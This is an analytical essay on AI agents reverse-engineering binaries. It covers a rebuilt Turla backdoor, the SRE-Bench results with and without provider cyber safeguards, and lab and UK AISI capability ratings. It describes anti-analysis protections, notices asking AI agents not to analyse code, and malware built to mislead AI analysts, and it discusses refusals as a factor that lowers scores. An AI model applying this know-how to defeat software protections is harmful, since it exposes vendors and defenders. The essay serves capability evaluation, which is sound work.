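In 2024 GPT-4 rebuilt 4 of 100 contest programs. In November 2026 the security firm Intezer reported that AI agents had rebuilt the source code of TinyTurla-NG, a backdoor that Cisco's researchers attribute to the Turla hacking group. Zorz (2026) writes in *AI reverse engineering let researchers add a new feature to Slack* that OpenAI's Codex agent ran the work with GPT-5.6, and the Chinese model Kimi K3 filled three supporting roles. The agents wrote about 3,100 lines of code, which compiled into a program with 1,072 functions, compared with 1,041 in the original. A comparison tool matched 1,034 of the original functions and rated the two binaries 92.8% similar.

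Intezer points out that similar structure doesn't guarantee the same behaviour, so it also compared each rebuilt function with the original in a readable translation of the machine code. The work covered one sample, and Intezer didn't publish how long it took or what it cost. Still, an analyst with a working, readable copy of a backdoor can test a theory about it by changing the code and running it, which is a much firmer basis for explaining an attack than summaries are.

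### Checking the agent's work

Practitioners now give agents much of the work but still review the conclusions themselves. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, September 2026) allows an agent to plan the work, run the tools and interpret the output, but the analyst still verifies the findings and is responsible for the conclusions. *What AI-generated malware looks like under the microscope* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Lindsay Kaye, who heads threat intelligence at HUMAN Security, also has a person review every conclusion before it goes out.

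Several of Zeltser's tips would have helped in 2024. Zeltser advises analysts to challenge an agent that treats defences against debugging as proof of malice, because clean software has them too. Clean software also has encryption functions, so KratosKnife's were not proof either. For each claim, analysts should ask whether the evidence is just a string, code that could perform the action, or the program performing it. GPT-3.5's theory about the `mssecsvc2.0` service rested largely on a name, which is only a string. Zeltser also advises confirming important claims by another method and describing the sample in neutral terms, since an agent may adopt the verdict the wording implies.

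Malware authors now also try to mislead AI analysts, which is one more reason to keep the agent in an isolated lab and check what it reports.

EURECOM's *Decompiling the Synergy* (2025), a study of people doing reverse engineering with AI help, found that novices gained the most from the help and reached expert-level comprehension of code. But validating the output still took expert knowledge, so novices were also the least able to tell when it was wrong. The AI was most useful for summarising unfamiliar code early on and least useful for finding security flaws, where false positives hurt both trust and performance. The participants worked on two puzzle-like challenges, mostly with GPT-4o, so newer models may give them fewer false leads.

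## Newer models on protected programs, and estimates of cyber capability

The strongest models of 2026 can solve the two puzzles from the EURECOM study without human help. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models the same programs and tools for reading code, including a decompiler, but no way to run the programs. On both puzzles, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored about the same as the best human participants or, at worst, one point lower out of seven.

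The puzzles are smaller than many real binaries. The successful agents fetched code from all over the program and rarely went back to it, which quickly fills a model's context. Doria and colleagues measured 4,000 real-world binaries and found that the decompiled code of 1.9% to 39.1% of them, depending on the group, was too long even for a context of 1 million tokens. The puzzles also don't test agents against the obfuscation, encryption or checks that hinder analysis in protected binaries.

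### SRE-Bench

The best evidence on large, protected programs comes from SRE-Bench, a benchmark first released in August 2026 and revised since. Spence, Assaderaghi and colleagues (2026) report in *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* that specialists spent over 5,000 hours writing the benchmark's 19 programs from scratch. The programs average about 16,900 lines and remain private, so models can't have seen them in training.

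An experiment with compression programs shows why privacy and size both matter. The researchers changed about 200 lines of a public compressor, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 solved all eight versions of the result, in about ten minutes and for $2 to $3 each. Both models also solved every version of a small private compressor. On the benchmark's own compressor, which is both private and large, GPT-5.6 Sol solved seven of eight versions, at an average cost of $31, and GPT-5.5 solved three, at an average cost of $24.

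The 19 programs yield 262 binaries. Sixteen programs come in eight unprotected and eight protected versions each, and three pieces of firmware (the software built into a device) come in two versions each. Every binary has six automatically graded tasks. For the compressor, the agent must write the missing decompressor and restore six archives exactly. For a dungeon game, it must trigger six hidden behaviours that never occur in normal play. The 1,572 tasks cover only 19 programs, so the benchmark is a narrower sample than the number of tasks suggests.

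The researchers also built 44 protections. An ordinary program might check for a debugger, a tool for pausing and inspecting programs, and exit if it finds one. An analyst can disable that check by changing a single instruction. The SRE-Bench protections instead use the result of the check to calculate a decryption key. If a debugger is attached, the key is wrong and the program fails deep in its code, with no sign of which defence caused the failure.

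Other protections decrypt small blocks of the program only when they are needed, so a snapshot of its memory captures just a fraction of the code. Some replace readable strings with plausible but false ones, like the misleading names that fooled earlier models. The researchers also tried using notices to ask AI agents not to analyse the program. GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 recognised these as harmless text in a single step, and in one configuration the notice helped an agent find the protected code.

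### Scores under public conditions

Spence and colleagues tested eight models roughly as a customer would get them, with the providers' cyber safeguards on. Each model ran in the same simple agent software at its highest reasoning setting, with a limit of 500 steps and six hours per binary. The averages exclude runs that produced nothing to grade because the model refused or ran out of context.

| Model | Gradable binaries (of 262) | Fully solved | Average score (of 6) | Malware only | Protected binaries only |
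|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 181 | 149 | 5.55 | 5.72 | 5.73 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 254 | 80 | 3.69 | 2.06 | 2.50 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 223 | 60 | 2.58 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 | 32 | 1.91 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 262 | 10 | 1.02 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 262 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.5 | 218 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| GLM-5.2 | 262 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

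The researchers isolated the effect of protection by comparing binaries they had compiled in the same way, with and without protection. Protection cut Fable 5.1's average score from 5.33 to 0.32 and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 4.69 to 2.50, while GPT-6 Astra's fell by only 0.10 points. The cost per point rose by a factor of 1.5 for GPT-6 Astra and 3.4 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Fable 5.1's average of 5.33 is somewhat inflated because some malware runs must be missing from it. Four of the sixteen programs in that comparison are malware, and Fable 5.1 averaged 0.19 on those, too low for an overall average of 5.33 if every run had been counted. The drop on protected binaries is still real, since Fable 5.1 earned 35 points on 111 gradable ones, and leaving out all the malware would raise that average to 0.44 at most.

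Malware was the hardest category for most models, partly because of strict grading. The agent must write a tool that cleans up an infected test system. It earns a point for each of six kinds of malicious behaviour, such as encrypting files or contacting a control server, only if the tool removes every trace of it, stops it from coming back and leaves harmless data alone. The agent loses all six points if the tool damages anything that was there before the infection. A model could therefore understand most of a sample and still score zero.

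Symbol stripping, which removes the names of functions and variables from a binary, also affected weak models more than strong ones. It lowered the scores of the four weakest models by 50% to 71%, and those of GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 by 10% to 15%. GPT-6 Astra, the best model, scored about the same with names (5.36) as without them (5.39). Earlier studies found that models relied on these names, but GPT-6 Astra mostly does not. Compiler optimisation, which rearranges code to make it faster and has long been an obstacle for human analysts, barely affected the four strongest models.

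### Refusals, safeguards and agent software

GPT-6 Astra fully solved 82% of its gradable binaries but only 57% of all 262, mainly because it often refused on safety grounds. Vals AI's *SRE Bench* (2026), the public leaderboard, counts every unfinished binary as a zero, so the choice of denominator matters when comparing its scores with other sources.

The refusals also changed what the test covered. None of Astra's 64 runs on the dungeon game produced a gradable result, apparently because its safeguards stopped the analysis, while at least 53 of its 64 runs on malware produced one. Games were also Astra's weakest category when it ran without safeguards, so 82% is probably slightly too high even as a measure of its skill.

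OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also ran in an unconstrained setting, with cyber safeguards off, no budget limit, the companies' own agent software (Codex and Claude Code), and four attempts per binary. In the table, pass@1 is the share of binaries solved in a single attempt, and pass@4 is the share solved in at least one of four. The protected column gives the lowest and highest results across eight combinations of protections.

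| Model | pass@1, all | pass@4, all | pass@1, unprotected | pass@1, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.0% | 99.2% | 88.7% | 82.8–90.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82.1% | 98.1% | 85.2% | 70.3–87.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | 56.8% | 72.5% | 63.9% | 40.6–54.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.8% | 68.7% | 63.5% | 43.8–50.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 53.9% | 61.8% | 53.9% | 50.0–53.1% |

Mythos 5.1's results suggest that safeguards, rather than a lack of ability, may explain Fable 5.1's collapse. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has stronger safeguards. In the unconstrained setting, protection made almost no difference to Mythos 5.1, which solved nearly every protocol and compression binary and failed on most games and malware.

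So the underlying model can handle these protections, and something about the public setting lowered Fable 5.1's results. The safeguards, the step and time limits, and the simpler agent software could each have contributed, but the tests don't separate their effects. The limits are probably not the main cause, since Fable 5.1's average run took 173 steps and about two hours, well short of the 500 steps and six hours allowed.

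Reasoning effort made an even bigger difference, so a model's score means little without the effort setting. GPT-5.6 Sol's pass@1 rose from 5.8% at medium effort to 55.8% at maximum, while its output grew about eightfold. GPT-6 Astra reached 72.2% at medium effort with about a seventh of the output that GPT-5.6 Sol produced at maximum.

Adding one sentence to the task description about how the grader would check the malware cleanup raised Opus 5.5's overall pass@1 from 76.3% to 82.1%, so some of its earlier failures were misunderstandings of the task.

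### Why 99.2% overstates practical use

GPT-6 Astra solved 191 of the 262 binaries in all four attempts, 33 in three, 23 in two and 13 in one. It never solved the remaining two. Both headline figures follow from these counts:

```
pass@4 = (191 + 33 + 23 + 13) / 262 = 99.2%

pass@1 = (4 × 191 + 3 × 33 + 2 × 23 + 1 × 13) / (4 × 262)
       = 922 / 1048
       = 88.0%
```

Four attempts help only if someone can tell which one is right. The benchmark uses a private grader to identify correct answers, but an analyst with four conflicting answers about a new piece of malware has no such grader, and picking one at random brings the success rate back down to 88%. Astra submitted both right and wrong answers for 69 binaries. Spence and colleagues did not test whether a model could choose among its own answers.

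How much this matters depends on the task. An agent that has written a decompressor can test it by compressing files of its own and checking that they come back intact. A malware cleanup is much harder to check, because a tool that misses one hidden trigger looks just like one that found them all.

### From obfuscated code to cyber capability

The weakness that Fang and colleagues found in 2024 suggests an argument about AI and hacking more generally:

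1. Models analyse obfuscated code less accurately than clear code.
2. Much real attack and defence involves binaries, many of them protected.
3. Tests on source code therefore overstate what models can do in practice.

The claim about obfuscation was true of every model in 2024 and is still true of most. *Can LLMs Deobfuscate Binary Code?* (April 2026) applied up to six kinds of obfuscation at once to 2,092 small C and C++ programs and had models clean up the decompiled code. Under the heaviest obfuscation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 preserved 62.9% of the programs' meaning. ChatDEOB, a model trained for deobfuscation, preserved 58.3%, and ReCopilot, trained for binary analysis in general, preserved 54.6%.

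These percentages come from comparing representations of the code rather than running it, so they don't show how many of the rewritten programs would work. The models are also old, and the reasoning model's lead is small, but more reasoning also helped on SRE-Bench. By autumn 2026, the loss ranged from almost none of the score for GPT-6 Astra to nearly all of it for weaker models.

The claim about binaries is roughly half true for attacks. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers have exploited, and Spence and colleagues report that 46.5% of them come from vendors that don't release source code. The rest come from vendors that release it for at least some products. An attacker can also choose a target with public code, or steal a password and skip code analysis. Defenders have less choice, because malware usually reaches them as a binary. Spence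 and colleagues cite an estimate of about 732,000 new malicious samples a day.

The conclusion also requires that models do worse on a binary than they would on the same program's source. Comparing different benchmarks can't establish this. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, which tests turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks, and 55.9% on SRE-Bench, but the two tests involve different work.

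Doria and colleagues ran a more direct test by letting the agents in their puzzle study read the original source code instead of decompiled code. They report that richer versions of the code substantially improved the results of open-weight models (ones that anyone can download) but made no significant difference for leading models. With two small programs and five runs per condition, the test could have missed a modest effect, but it should have shown a difference if working from binaries severely handicapped the best models.

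I would therefore limit the argument to weaker models and to models running under tight constraints. For GPT-6 Astra, a strong result on source code is probably a fair guide to its performance on a binary of 17,000 lines. Neither study covers programs of a million lines, where finding the relevant code is a problem in itself.

### Who benefits from the weakness

When models are poor at reverse engineering, whoever shipped a binary is protected, because malware stays hidden from defenders and flaws in commercial software stay hidden from attackers. Both protections weaken as models improve. Zorz reports that the Intezer project that rebuilt the Turla backdoor also rebuilt source code for Slack and Apple's Finder.

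*Cheap AI-Assisted Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (2026), a law article by Ilan Mandel, James Grimmelmann and others, argues that existing rules generally permit reverse engineering because its cost and the expertise it requires prevent most copying and theft. Cheap AI analysis removes that barrier, which puts pressure on trade secret, copyright and computer misuse law.

Safeguards can hinder defenders more than attackers. A public model may refuse a defender's requests, but an attacker can download Kimi K3 and run it without a provider's restrictions. Kimi K3 matched the best humans on the two small puzzles, but its performance on the SRE-Bench protections is unknown because Spence and colleagues didn't include it.

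### How current estimates use reverse engineering

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rates the model "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives this rating to models it expects either to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or to plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal. As evidence, the announcement cites the reverse engineering scores of 88.0% and 99.2% from SRE-Bench, alongside tests of writing exploits. It also reports that experts saw Astra break into hardened browsers through previously unknown flaws, which is closer to the definition of "Critical" than any reverse engineering score.

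The announcement misleadingly compares Opus 5's 12.5% on SRE-Bench with Astra's 88.0%. Opus 5's score matches its result under public conditions, but Astra's comes from the unconstrained setting. Anthropic's later Opus 5.5 scored 82.1% in the unconstrained setting.

Familiarity with the test material may matter more than the difference between source code and binaries. The announcement also reports that Astra scored 100% on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version made from vulnerabilities found between June and August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer vulnerabilities may simply be harder to exploit, but OpenAI built the new version because it was concerned that models had seen the old ones.

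Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes them as its strongest models to date for cyber work. As evidence, it cites four tests on which Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5, at least two of which, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox 147, involve open-source software. On SRE-Bench, Mythos 5.1 solved nearly all the protocol binaries but only about 8% of the malware, a gap that a single rating for cyber capability would hide. Spence and colleagues report that Anthropic's later system card for Opus 5.5 treats attacks on binaries and attacks on source code as separate capabilities.

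The British government's estimate comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The designers had not deliberately planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), and the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The result is strong evidence that the model can find and follow a route through a network, but only indirect evidence about protected binaries, because the test gives no separate score for reverse engineering.
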